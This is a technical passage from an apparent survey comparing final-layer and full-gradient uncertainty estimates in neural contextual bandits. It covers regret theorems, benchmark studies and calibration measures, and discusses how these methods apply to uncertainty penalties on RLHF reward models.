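Real inputs fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table. Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, examined the worst case. They show that

d̃ ≥ TK · log(1 + λ₀/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ),

so if λ₀ and λ stay fixed as inputs accumulate, the effective dimension must grow almost in proportion to T. The condition that makes the proof work therefore also makes its conclusion empty. The smallest eigenvalue can instead shrink as more inputs arrive, and then d̃ may stay small. But the layer width required by the second step of the proof grows like 1/λ₀⁴, so the network has to become wider still.

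Raising λ does not always help, because the bound also contains √λ·S. Deb and colleagues prove that the bound is at least of order T, whatever λ is, for rewards whose inner product with every eigenvector of G stays above a constant. Such a reward varies as much along the kernel's least important directions as along its most important ones, which makes it about as irregular as noise. Human preferences are presumably smoother. The result also concerns only the bound. Deb and colleagues do not show that NeuralUCB's actual regret is linear, and it may be far lower than the bound.

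The problem extends beyond contrived rewards. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) reports that bounds of this form are generally superlinear when inputs have more than one dimension, unless one makes restrictive assumptions about the inputs. Deb and colleagues are more optimistic about kernels whose eigenvalues decay polynomially, and say that d̃ can grow only logarithmically for them. Which view is more accurate for language-model responses depends on how the kernel's eigenvalues decay on those responses.

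SupNeuralUCB, a variant by Kassraie and Krause, has a better regret bound. It sorts the rounds into groups so that the noise within a group is independent of the learner's choices, and its bound grows like √(complexity × T) instead of complexity × √T. If the complexity term grows like T^0.7, the older bound grows like T^1.2, which is uninformative because it grows faster than T, and the newer one grows like T^0.85.

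Deb and colleagues avoid effective dimension. Their algorithm, NeuSquareCB, trains the network by online regression and picks actions at random, giving an action lower probability the further its score falls below the best. It uses no data matrix or confidence width. Its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, even when an adversary chooses the inputs. The bound for a second version replaces T with the total loss of the best policy, which is a large improvement when that policy is nearly perfect.

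This matters for the comparison of widths because it means low regret doesn't require valid confidence intervals. The algorithm offers little to someone who wants to penalise uncertain rewards, since it never estimates how uncertain a particular score is. The √K factor is also a problem if the actions are all the responses a language model could write. The analysis still assumes a very wide network with a non-singular kernel.

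### The bias in the final-layer theorem

Xu and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for Neural-LinUCB, their algorithm that explores only in the head. Let d be the number of final-layer features. Leaving out logarithms and factors for depth and dimension, the bound is

regret ≲ d√T + m^(−1/6) · T · E, with E = √((**r** − **r̂**)ᵀG⁻¹(**r** − **r̂**)).

Here **r̂** is the vector of the network's scores, each computed with the weights in use at the time. The first part is the usual bound for a linear bandit with d features, and the second comes from errors in the representation. If the misfit E stays constant and m is at least T³, the second part is also of order √T.

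A constant E is a strong assumption, because E can grow with the number of inputs. If the scores are off by 0.1 on each of 10,000 unrelated inputs, E is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, and with a million such inputs it is 100. E stays bounded only if the errors shrink as the data grow, or if they lie mostly along directions where the kernel has large eigenvalues.

The proof also gives an exact expression for the uncertainty that a final-layer width omits. It writes the true reward as

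r⋆(x) = θ⋆ᵀφ(x) + b(x), with b(x) = h₀(x)ᵀv,

where h₀(x) is the derivative of the score in the representation weights, taken at the initial weights and rescaled like g, and v is a vector of length at most E. The term b(x) is the part of the reward that the head θ⋆ leaves unexplained with the current features. Every rating contains it, so the ridge estimate of the head absorbs some of it:

θ̂ = θ⋆ + A⁻¹ Σ b(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ) + (noise and shrinkage).

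Lemma A.4, the paper's confidence result, bounds θ̂ − θ⋆ only after subtracting the middle term. The ellipsoid is therefore centred on θ̂ minus a bias vector, which nobody can compute because b depends on the unknown reward. An algorithm that centres the ellipsoid on θ̂ misplaces it by that vector.

For a new response x, the lemma gives

|φ(x)ᵀθ̂ − r⋆(x)| ≤ β√(φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x)) + |(h₀(x) − CᵀA⁻¹φ(x))ᵀv|,

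with C = Σφᵢh₀(xᵢ)ᵀ. Apart from the use of initial weights, the vector in the last term is the residual r from the previous section, which the gradient width includes and the final-layer width leaves out.

In the three-weight network, the final-layer width is the same at the training input (1, 0) and at (1, 3). But if the true weights are w = (1, 0.5), the omitted term is 0 at (1, 0) and 1.5 at (1, 3).

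In the proof, the bound on b does not shrink as the layers get wider. But regret depends only on differences between actions in the same round, so a bias shared by all actions would not increase it. To make the bias nearly equal across actions, Xu and colleagues assume that the derivative of φ with respect to w, at the initial weights, differs between two inputs by at most ℓ‖x − x′‖ for some constant ℓ. After the rescaling, this makes the difference between h₀(x) and h₀(x′) shrink at a rate of ℓ/√m.

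That assumption is hard to reconcile with a non-singular kernel, which the theorem also requires. At the initial weights, φ is zero, so the kernel comes entirely from h₀. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is λ₀, then ‖h₀(x) − h₀(x′)‖² is at least about 2λ₀ for any two inputs, however wide the layers are. Both conditions can hold in a wide network only if ℓ grows at least as fast as √(λ₀m). In that case, the bias adds a term of order T·E to the bound that doesn't shrink as the layers widen.

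The proof also allows training to move the representation weights only slightly, by at most order 1/(√m·T·n^4.5) after n gradient steps. Since φ starts at zero, the final-layer features stay close to zero, and almost all of the reward ends up in b. In a trained reward model, by contrast, the features carry most of the information about the reward. So the theorem supports final-layer widths when the representation error is negligible, but it gives little reason to expect that it will be.

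Later work improves the treatment of noise. In *Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Bui, Mallada and Liu (2024) give the algorithm an upper bound on the noise variance in each round. With those bounds, they prove a better regret guarantee than earlier neural UCB methods have. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) takes a similar approach to pairwise preferences, using an estimate of each label's variance in the training loss. Knowing the noise variance more accurately can tighten the interval, but b is an error in the features and would remain even if the labels had no noise.

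### The constant in the reward-model theorem

Zhang and colleagues carried the final-layer bound over to reward models trained on Bradley–Terry preferences. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|r⋆(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ β√(φ(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x, y)) + const,

where r̂ is the model's score and M is their data matrix, which sums over single responses. They then drop the constant, on the grounds that it is the same for every response and so doesn't affect comparisons of uncertainty.

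The constant is a worst-case bound on h₀(x, y)ᵀv, the term b from before, so it is the same for every response even though b varies. Suppose the width part of the bound is 0.5 for response A and 0.7 for response B, and the constant is 2. The bounds are then 2.5 and 2.7, so B ranks as more uncertain with or without the constant. But the representation error might be 2 for A and 0 for B, in which case A's score could be off by 2.5 and B's by at most 0.7.

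Dropping the term is legitimate when the representation error has about the same size and sign for all the responses being compared. An error that depends only on the prompt meets this condition, because it shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally and does not change their ranking. Dropping the term is also harmless when the error is small compared with the confidence widths. Neither condition seems likely to hold once a policy is trained against the scores, because the policy moves towards responses that the representation overrates, and the error then differs systematically between those responses and the rest.

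The proof has another gap. Its derivation of the ellipsoid for the head assumes that θ⋆ᵀφ alone generated the preference labels. This step has no counterpart to the bias vector in Xu and colleagues' lemma, although the next step includes the extra term in the true reward. If b affects the rewards, it also affects the labels, and through them the centre of the ellipsoid.

The theorem also bounds the error in the absolute reward of a single response, which comparisons cannot determine. A bound on reward differences would avoid this problem.

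The assumption of infinite layer width also makes the bound hard to apply to transformers. In Xu and colleagues' network, the layer that feeds the head has a fixed number of units d, while the width m of the other layers grows. In a transformer, the final embedding is usually about as wide as the layers before it. The representation part of Xu and colleagues' bound contains the factor d^(5/2)·m^(−1/6), which shrinks as m grows if d stays fixed, but grows like m^(7/3) if d equals m.

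### Bounds for preference data

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, proved a bound on reward differences using gradients with respect to all the weights. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions in each round and observes only which one the annotator prefers. Their algorithm first picks the action with the highest score. To pick the second, it adds a bonus to each action's score and takes the highest total. The bonus is the width of the gradient difference between that action and the first. This favours a second action that scores well and whose comparison with the first would be informative.

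Their Theorem 1 states that, with high probability and for any two inputs offered in the same round,

|(r⋆(x) − r⋆(x′)) − (r̂(x) − r̂(x′))| ≤ β · width(g₀(x) − g₀(x′)) + 2ε.

The linearisation error ε falls to order 1/T when the layers are wide enough. The data matrix is built from gradient differences, so the bound applies to reward differences, which are all that can be learned from comparisons. The theorem needs no separate term for representation bias because the gradient features include the representation weights.

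The proof follows the one for NeuralUCB. Verma and colleagues replace squared error with the cross-entropy loss that reward models use, and they replace the ridge-regression formula with the condition that the gradient of this loss is zero after training. Apart from a term for the size of the reward function, the regret bound is of order d̃√T/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. The bound is weak when some comparisons are very one-sided, because κ is then small.

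The effective dimension here is larger than NeuralUCB's because it counts every pair of actions in a round instead of every action, and ten actions make 45 pairs. The bound is informative only if d̃ grows more slowly than √T. Verma and colleagues assume this but do not prove it, so Deb and colleagues' objection applies to this result too.

Verma and colleagues note that their Theorem 1 can serve as a guarantee on the reward model in RLHF. The guarantee holds for a fully connected network that meets the conditions on layer width, and for responses that were among those offered. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and computes an implicit reward from the language model's probabilities. ActiveDPO uses the width of the gradient difference to choose which pairs annotators label.

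Lin and colleagues also derive their result for fully connected networks and only argue that it extends to transformers. The algorithm they run also differs from the one in the theorem. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so the unmodified criterion would favour short responses, and they correct for this by scaling every gradient to length 1. The correction is sensible, but it changes the features, and the proof doesn't cover the new ones.

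### Networks that barely change

All of these proofs rely on the network staying close to its linear approximation. In NeuralUCB's analysis, training moves the weights by a total distance of at most 2√(t/(mλ)) after t rounds. With m = 1,000,000 units per layer, t = 1,000 rounds and λ = 1, that is about 0.06. The initial weights of a single hidden layer have length about 1,400, so training changes them by less than 0.005%. These tiny changes add up across many weights and still change the scores, but the gradient features are almost the same at the end of training as at the start.

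The theory therefore describes a linear model on fixed random features, with almost no feature learning. Zhou and colleagues also analyse a variant, NeuralUCB₀, that runs ridge regression on the initial gradients and never trains the network. Its regret bound is comparable to NeuralUCB's, so the bounds do not measure what training adds. They nevertheless expect the trained version to do better, and it did in their experiments.

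Another difference from this setting is that reward models start training from pretrained weights, not random ones. Fine-tuning often changes these weights only slightly, so a linear model around them could be reasonably accurate, and its gradient features would be far more informative than random ones. Zhang and colleagues defend their assumptions by citing earlier work that analysed the fine-tuning of language models with the neural tangent kernel. But the theorems above use the random starting point to show that the kernel converges and that the linearisation error is small, so neither conclusion carries over automatically to a pretrained transformer.

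Zhou et al. left analysing NeuralUCB outside the kernel regime to future work, and the later results by Deb et al., Verma et al. and Lin et al. still assume very wide networks. In the kernel regime, the case for gradient features is fairly clear, because their ellipsoid contains the true reward up to a linearisation error that vanishes as the layers get wider, whereas the final-layer ellipsoid needs a correction that nobody can compute. These theorems guarantee neither bound for a network that learns its features, so how well each one works has to be tested by experiment.

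## What the bandit benchmarks showed

A 2020 paper reported that NeuralUCB, which uses confidence widths computed from the full gradient, had lower regret than the methods it was compared with on four datasets. Another 2020 paper reported that a final-layer method had lower regret than NeuralUCB on three of those datasets. Both results are probably correct, because the experiments differed in much more than the features they used.

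Most bandit benchmarks of these methods are from 2018 to 2022 and are now outdated. Their networks were small, with as few as 420 weights, and were trained from scratch during the experiment. But these benchmarks were the first to compare final-layer and full-gradient confidence widths on networks that learn their features, a case the theorems do not cover.

### Bandits made from labelled data

Most of the benchmarks start from a classification dataset. In each round the learner receives the inputs of one example, picks a class, and gets a reward of 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise. A wrong pick does not reveal the right class. In the Statlog dataset, for instance, the learner uses nine sensor readings from a space shuttle flight to pick one of seven states of the radiator system. The experimenters know all the labels, so they can compute the regret exactly.

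Riquelme and colleagues collected eight problems, most of this type and a few with graded rewards, such as users' ratings of jokes. They compared 53 configurations of various algorithms, running each one 50 times. All the neural methods used the same network, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Most of the algorithms explored by Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random from those that are plausible given the data and picks the best action under that model. An action with an uncertain reward sometimes gets a high value in the draw, so the learner tries it, much as it would with a UCB bonus.

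The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, using the settings the researchers chose before any tuning. The last two columns are for the wheel bandit, an artificial problem described below.

| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Jester | Wheel, δ = 0.95 | Wheel, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-linear | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 75.4 | 11.4 | 52.6 |
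| Same network, greedy choice | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 69.9 | 104.7 | 104.2 |
| Bayesian linear regression on raw inputs | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 61.9 | 10.7 | 57.9 |
| Same regression, diagonal of the data matrix | 3.5 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 60.6 | 9.8 | 57.4 |
| Same regression, diagonal of the inverse | 86.8 | 28.3 | 73.8 | 63.2 | 11.5 | 53.6 |

Neural-linear did well but did not rank first overall. Its three configurations had mean ranks between 17.4 and 22.4 across the suite, and 17.4 was the best of any method with a neural network. Purely greedy networks ranked around 29 to 31. Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, with no network, had the best overall rank, 13.9. It lost on Statlog and Covertype, which need a nonlinear model, but won clearly on Jester.

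Riquelme and colleagues think neural-linear did well because it separates learning features from estimating uncertainty. The regression on the final layer has an exact solution, which the algorithm can update after every observation. Methods that learn the features and the uncertainty together need many training steps to converge, and a bandit algorithm has to choose actions before then. In these experiments, half-trained uncertainty estimates sometimes led to very poor decisions.

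None of the 53 configurations used gradient features, since NeuralUCB did not exist yet. So the study shows that a final-layer method can work well in practice, but not whether a gradient method would have worked better.

### The wheel bandit

Greedy choice did well on several of the real datasets and beat neural-linear on Covertype. Riquelme and colleagues therefore designed a problem where greedy choice fails. In the wheel bandit, the context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. Action 1 has a mean reward of 1.2 everywhere. The other four have a mean reward of 1.0, except in the outer ring beyond radius δ, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, has a mean reward of 50. The ring covers a fraction 1 − δ² of the disc, which is just under 10% for δ = 0.95 and 2% for δ = 0.99.

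Every learner starts by trying each action three times. With δ = 0.95, the chance of getting the large reward at least once in those tries is only about one in four. A greedy learner that has not seen the large reward will settle on action 1, where it gets no evidence that another action is better. A learner that never leaves action 1 has about 120% of the regret of random choice for δ = 0.95 and 104% for δ = 0.99. The greedy network had 105% and 104%, so at δ = 0.99 it practically never found the large reward.

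Neural-linear reduced these figures to 11% and 53%, but linear regression on the two raw coordinates did about as well, with 11% and 58%. A linear score models the wheel crudely but can still identify the right quadrant, and a mistaken try inside the ring loses only 0.2 in reward, while missing a large reward forgoes 48.8. The wheel bandit therefore tests whether an algorithm explores enough. It is a weak test of whether learned features leave out some of the uncertainty, because two raw inputs are enough to do well.

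The results also depend heavily on tuning. When the researchers tuned neural-linear on Statlog, its mean rank across the real datasets improved from 22 to 17.4, but its regret on the wheel at δ = 0.95 rose from 11% to 36%. Exploring cautiously works well on Statlog because one action is right about 80% of the time.

### Two kinds of diagonal approximation

Researchers usually run NeuralUCB with only the diagonal of its data matrix, so it matters how much error this introduces. Riquelme and colleagues tested two diagonal approximations on linear models, where they could also compute the exact answer. One inverts only the diagonal of the data matrix, as NeuralUCB implementations do. The other inverts the full matrix and keeps the diagonal of the inverse.

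In the earlier example of length and accuracy, the exact width of the familiar response φ = (1, 1) was 0.28. Keeping only the diagonal of the data matrix gives 0.39, and keeping only the diagonal of the inverse gives 1.02. With the second approximation, a learner would keep exploring familiar responses.

Using only the diagonal of the data matrix gives nearly the same regret as using the full matrix on every problem in the table, while using the diagonal of the inverse gives much higher regret on Mushroom, Statlog and Covertype. In a simulated linear problem with 20 actions, the diagonal of the data matrix gave lower regret than the exact posterior.

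This is some evidence against blaming the diagonal for NeuralUCB's failures, but it comes from models with 2 to 389 raw inputs, and gradient features are much more correlated than raw inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the score with respect to a first-layer weight is the input entering that weight times a factor for the hidden unit. With 100 hidden units, the gradient therefore contains up to 100 rescaled copies of every input. The diagonal of the data matrix distorts widths most when features are copies of each other, as the example with a thousand identical features showed.

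### The first tests of NeuralUCB

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on simulated rewards and on real data. In the simulations, each of four actions had a random vector x of 20 numbers, and the reward was one of three nonlinear functions of x, such as cos(3xᵀa) for a fixed vector a, plus noise with standard deviation 1. The network had one hidden layer of 20 units and 420 weights. They mention the diagonal approximation only for the real data, so the simulations presumably used the full 420 × 420 matrix.

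The experiments on real data used Covertype, Magic, Statlog and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 15,000 rounds per dataset and 100 hidden units in the network. The researchers kept only the diagonal of the matrix in these experiments to reduce computation. A full matrix was impractical for MNIST, where the network had about 784,000 weights. But the network had only about 2,100 weights on Magic and 5,700 on Statlog, so a full matrix would have fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory. Running both versions on these two datasets would have shown how much worse the approximation performs.

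NeuralUCB had lower regret than the linear and kernel methods, and three of the comparisons show where its advantage came from:

- A network with the same training but ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action in a small fraction of rounds, did worse than NeuralUCB and better than the linear methods. The gradient bonus therefore added something beyond the network's predictions.
- NeuralUCB₀, the variant that never trains the network, did worse than NeuralUCB. It also did worse than the trained network with ε-greedy exploration, so learning the features mattered more than how the algorithm explored.
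- An ensemble of ten networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, came close to NeuralUCB on some datasets, at the price of training ten networks.

Zhou and colleagues included no neural-linear method among their seven baselines, though they describe two such methods. Their results show that exploring with gradient widths beats exploring at random, but not whether final-layer widths would have done as well. Testing this in the simulations would have required only a 20 × 20 matrix.

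### Neural-LinUCB against NeuralUCB

A few months later, Xu and colleagues made the missing comparison by testing their final-layer algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, against NeuralUCB, Neural-Linear and a linear method on Statlog, Magic and Covertype. They ran the algorithms for 15,000 rounds and repeated the experiment ten times. The networks had two hidden layers of width 2,000.

All three neural methods beat the linear one, and Neural-LinUCB had the lowest regret on every dataset. It was also faster:

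| Dataset | Neural-LinUCB, seconds | NeuralUCB, seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 783 | 19,028 | 24 |
| Magic | 7,263 | 18,579 | 2.6 |
| Covertype | 3,443 | 11,941 | 3.5 |

These times probably reflect training as much as computing the widths. Neural-LinUCB took nine times as long on Magic as on Statlog, even though Magic has two actions to Statlog's seven and so required fewer widths. Training stopped early once the loss had levelled off, which could easily have happened sooner for some datasets and algorithms than for others. The ratio of 24 is therefore a poor guide to how much longer gradient features take in general.

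In the regret comparison, NeuralUCB again used a diagonal matrix, while Neural-LinUCB used the full matrix for its head. Xu and colleagues name this difference as a possible reason for the result. They also suggest that exploring over all the weights may lead training to solutions that generalise poorly, but their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

All the methods also used the same multiplier, 0.02, for their exploration bonus, even though the widths it multiplies are on different scales. In the example with a thousand copied features and a hundred observations, the exact width is 0.1 and the diagonal one is 3.15. Multiplying by 0.02 gives bonuses of 0.002 and 0.063, so the diagonal method's exploration bonus is about 30 times as large from the same observations. Zhou and colleagues had searched over multipliers from 0.01 to 10 in their simulations and kept the best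 one. If Xu and colleagues had done the same for each method, the gap might have shrunk or even reversed.

### Later comparisons

In *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees*, Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues (2022) gave NeuralUCB the tuning it had lacked. They also proposed BanditSRL, an algorithm that changes how the network learns its final-layer features. BanditSRL adds a term to the training loss that rewards features for which the data from good actions also cover the directions that other actions use. Once these directions are well covered, the learner can rule out bad actions without trying them again.

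BanditSRL also has a rule for when to stop exploring. It takes the best action if that action's lead over each other action is large enough relative to the width of the difference between the two actions' final-layer features.

The comparison covered Statlog, Magic, Covertype, Mushroom and a mild version of the wheel, with 20 runs each. All the methods retrained their networks on the same schedule. Tirinzoni and colleagues picked the best bonus multiplier for NeuralUCB on each dataset but kept the same settings throughout for their own algorithm, BanditSRL. BanditSRL still matched or beat NeuralUCB. However, NeuralUCB again used a diagonal matrix, and BanditSRL had an extra loss and a stopping rule, so the result reflects those additions more than final-layer widths alone.

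NeuralUCB needed tuning because the theoretical multiplier for its gradient bonus was too large to use. For the final-layer bonus, with only ten features, the linear formula gave a usable multiplier. This is a practical advantage of final-layer methods, but it doesn't make the resulting interval valid, because the linear formula assumes that the features can express the reward exactly.

In another experiment from the same study, final-layer UCB methods with ten units in the last hidden layer kept making the same mistakes on the wheel, so their regret grew linearly. With 50 units they did much better. Tirinzoni and colleagues think that the ten-unit layer could not represent the reward well enough and that this misled the exploration. If they are right, this is a practical example of the representation bias in the Neural-LinUCB theorem. Layers of 100 or 1,000 units caused a different problem,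 because they gave the algorithm many more directions to explore.

Random exploration was less sensitive to such errors, and ε-greedy often beat the UCB methods in this study. ε-greedy only has to try a handful of actions, while a UCB method has to learn about every direction in feature space. That advantage would not apply to language models, which have far too many possible responses to try at random.

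The name "NeuralTS" is used for two different algorithms. Xu and colleagues describe NeuralTS, short for Neural Thompson Sampling, as a 2020 algorithm that explores over all the network's weights, like NeuralUCB. Tirinzoni and colleagues use the name for Thompson sampling on the final layer, which is a neural-linear method. A result for "NeuralTS" may therefore come from either a full-gradient or a final-layer method.

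*Benchmark on Linear and Neural Bandits*, a replication that accompanies the Calvera software library, tested NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling and Neural-Linear, along with linear methods, on Covertype, Statlog, MNIST and the wheel for 20,480 rounds each. NeuralUCB appeared to do best on all of them except Covertype, where the linear methods beat all the neural ones. Both Riquelme and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found the reverse on Covertype, and the replication does not explain the difference.

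This benchmark's evidence for gradient widths is weak. The multiplier on the UCB bonus was 0.00001, so a width of 1 would add 0.00001 to a predicted reward between 0 and 1. Unless the widths were in the thousands, NeuralUCB was choosing greedily. The developers also adjusted another setting for each dataset to keep the algorithms from failing, and all the runs used a single random seed. The results suggest that a well-trained network needs little deliberate exploration on these problems.

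*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) offers similar evidence. The "feel-good" variant of Thompson sampling favours models that predict high rewards, so it explores more aggressively than the standard version. It performed best in linear problems but tended to be weaker with neural networks on six real datasets, in a comparison that also included NeuralUCB. The researchers had expected aggressive exploration to suit real data.

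One recent benchmark uses embeddings from a pretrained language model, which brings it closer to reward models. In *CB-Orchestrator*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which of several problem-solving programs would answer a given question correctly. Their method adds a bonus computed from the network's inputs, which are frozen text embeddings of the question and the program, so training cannot change the bonus's features. After training, the method's accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over a mathematics and a programming benchmark, was 68.96%, compared with 68.28% for greedy choice and about 67.4% for a fully linear method. NeuralUCB scored lowest of the trained methods, and the researchers attribute this to excessive exploration.

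The differences are small. On the mathematics benchmark, the researchers' method beat greedy choice by 1.24 percentage points, or about six of 486 questions. The learner could not try the same question-program pair twice, which forced even the greedy version to explore. When the researchers lifted this restriction, the lead grew to 2.14 points.

### What else differed between the methods

A controlled comparison would give both methods the same network and data, use a full matrix for each, and tune λ and the multiplier separately. The simulated problems of Zhou et al. are small enough for this, but they tested only the gradient method on them. The two studies that clearly document both methods, Xu et al. and Tirinzoni et al., compare a full final-layer matrix with a diagonal gradient matrix. Their results show that the final-layer method is a good practical choice when a full gradient matrix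 is too large to use, but they cannot establish that the gradient features themselves are worse.

The choice of datasets also makes it hard to see any difference between widths, because even a perfect width can add little where greedy choice already does well. In a problem made from classification data, a greedy learner corrects many of its own mistakes. If it picks a wrong class, it gets a reward of 0, lowers its estimated reward for that class on similar inputs, and soon tries another. It gets stuck only if a mediocre action gives enough reward to keep its estimate high, as in the wheel problem.

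Features also change whenever the network retrains, so a data matrix built from the old features can give the wrong widths. Suppose a network has two final-layer features, and a hundred training inputs all have φ = (1, 0). With λ = 1, the data matrix has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. Now suppose retraining swaps the two units along with their head weights. Every score stays the same, but the familiar inputs now have φ = (0, 1). If the algorithm keeps the old matrix, it gives them a width of 1 instead of about 0.1, and it gives an unfamiliar input with φ = (1, 0) a width of about 0.1 instead of 1.

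Riquelme and colleagues avoid such stale features by recomputing all past features after each retraining, but this takes a lot of computation over a long run. On Covertype, with 150,000 rounds and retraining every 20 rounds, it would take more than 500 million forward passes. Zhou and colleagues mention a limited-memory version of neural-linear by Zahavy and Mannor, which approximates the mean and variance of the posterior.

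Neural-LinUCB keeps its old feature vectors, but two details of its training reduce the harm. Each retraining starts from the same initial weights, and the loss measures how well the new features predict past rewards when combined with the head weights recorded when each reward was observed. A swap like the one above would make those predictions wrong and raise the loss. The features can still drift in directions that leave the predictions unchanged, and the confidence widths depend on those directions too.

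NeuralUCB has the same problem, because its matrix adds up gradients computed with weights from different stages of training. This is harmless in the theory, where the weights barely change, but NeuralUCB outperformed NeuralUCB₀, which suggests that training substantially changed the small networks Zhou and colleagues used. Recomputing the old gradients would require a backward pass as well as a forward pass for every past example.

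### What changes for a reward model trained once

Several of these difficulties disappear if a developer trains a reward model once on a fixed set of comparisons. After training, a single pass over the data gives the features of every comparison under the final weights, so the matrix contains no stale features. Its features become stale if the developer later retrains the model on new comparisons and keeps the old matrix.

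Neural-linear had an advantage in the 2018 benchmark partly because slower methods had to act before they had converged. Reward modeling also removes this time pressure, because a developer can train the model until it converges and compute the confidence widths afterwards. A method that did badly in a bandit because it converged slowly may therefore do better here.

The learner's choices also no longer determine its data. In a bandit, a small error in the widths changes which actions the learner tries, which changes the next estimate, and so on. Riquelme and colleagues simulated this with linear models and found that an approximate method's posterior ended up further from the exact one when the method collected its own data than when it was fitted to data the exact method had collected.

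The effects of a diagonal matrix, the choice of multiplier and the limits of the final-layer features still matter in RLHF. But the success of greedy choice should not reassure anyone training a language model, because the RLHF equivalent, a policy trained on the plain score, lacks the fresh feedback that corrects a greedy bandit.

### Low regret does not require accurate widths

An algorithm can have low regret even if its widths are wrong. Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.9 for one action and 0.3 for another, and the multiplier is 0.02. The bonus changes the choice only if the second action's width exceeds the first's by more than 30, so errors that keep the difference below 30 don't affect regret. In the linear simulation where a diagonal approximation beat the exact posterior, worse uncertainty estimates led to better choices.

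Regret also penalises a different error from the one that matters most for a reward model. A bandit algorithm that overrates an action soon corrects the score. Underrating a good action and giving it too small a width is more harmful, because the learner then never tries it. With a frozen reward model and an uncertainty penalty, the more harmful error is to overrate a bad response and give it too small a width, because the policy can exploit the mistake. Underrating a good response only makes the policy miss one opportunity among many. A width could do well on every benchmark in this section and still be too small for the bad responses that the reward model overrates.

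The table lists what each study compared.

| Study | Features used for uncertainty | Matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riquelme and colleagues | Final layer | Full, recomputed after retraining | Best mean rank among neural methods; no gradient method tested |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulations | Gradient, 420 weights | Presumably full | NeuralUCB beat linear, kernel and ε-greedy baselines; no neural-linear method tested |
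| Zhou and colleagues, real data | Gradient | Diagonal | Similar, with an ensemble close behind on some datasets |
| Xu and colleagues | Final layer and gradient | Full for final layer, diagonal for gradient | Final layer had lower regret on all three datasets, with one shared multiplier |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues | Final layer and gradient | Full for final layer, diagonal for gradient | Final layer with an extra loss matched or beat tuned NeuralUCB |
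| *Benchmark on Linear and Neural Bandits* | Final layer and gradient | Not stated for NeuralUCB | NeuralUCB seemed best on three of four problems, with almost no exploration and one seed |
| *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* | Sampled network weights, with NeuralUCB as a baseline | – | More aggressive exploration tended to do worse with neural networks |
| Sun and colleagues | Frozen text embeddings, with NeuralUCB as a baseline | Data matrix of the embeddings | NeuralUCB scored lowest of the trained methods, by small margins |

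## Direct comparisons on prediction tasks

On a prediction task, unlike in a bandit, researchers can train one network, fix its weights, and compute both kinds of width from the same data. Wilson and colleagues did this for regression, image classification and a small language model. They knew of only one earlier direct comparison, on a one-dimensional toy problem. They concluded that the final layer does about as well as the full gradient with far less computation. Their results support this well for test inputs that resemble the training data, but less clearly for unfamiliar ones.

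### Three ways to score an uncertainty estimate

A classifier is **calibrated** if its accuracy matches its confidence at every level, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.06. For regression, calibration is measured by comparing how often an interval should contain the answer with how often it does.

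Calibration is a weak test on its own. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every input has zero calibration error, but its confidence doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* adds that the measured error depends on the choice of bins, and that good calibration on ordinary test data is a poor predictor of behaviour on shifted data.

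The **log-likelihood** is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Papers often report its negative, so lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation s, the negative log-likelihood is

½ log(2πs²) + (y − μ)²/(2s²).

If the prediction is off by 2, the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is 2.92 for a standard deviation of s = 1 and 2.11 for s = 2. If the prediction is exactly right, it is 0.92 for s = 1 and 1.61 for s = 2. The measure therefore penalises both overconfidence and needless caution. It also rewards better predictions, which Thakur and colleagues objected to.

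**Out-of-distribution detection** tests whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the widths rank inputs, so tuning β, which multiplies every width by the same number, doesn't change it.

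### The random-matrix argument

Wilson and colleagues begin with a theoretical comparison. They treat each kernel as a prior over functions, in which inputs with a high kernel value tend to have similar outputs. They then ask how probable the training labels are under that prior. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy,

F = ½ yᵀC⁻¹y + ½ log det C + (n/2) log 2π, with C = K/λ + τI.

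K is the matrix of kernel values between the n training inputs, y is the list of labels and τ is the noise variance. A low free energy means that the labels have high probability under the prior. Wilson and colleagues use free energy as a proxy for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, reasoning that a prior that explains the data well also gives a more faithful spread of plausible functions.

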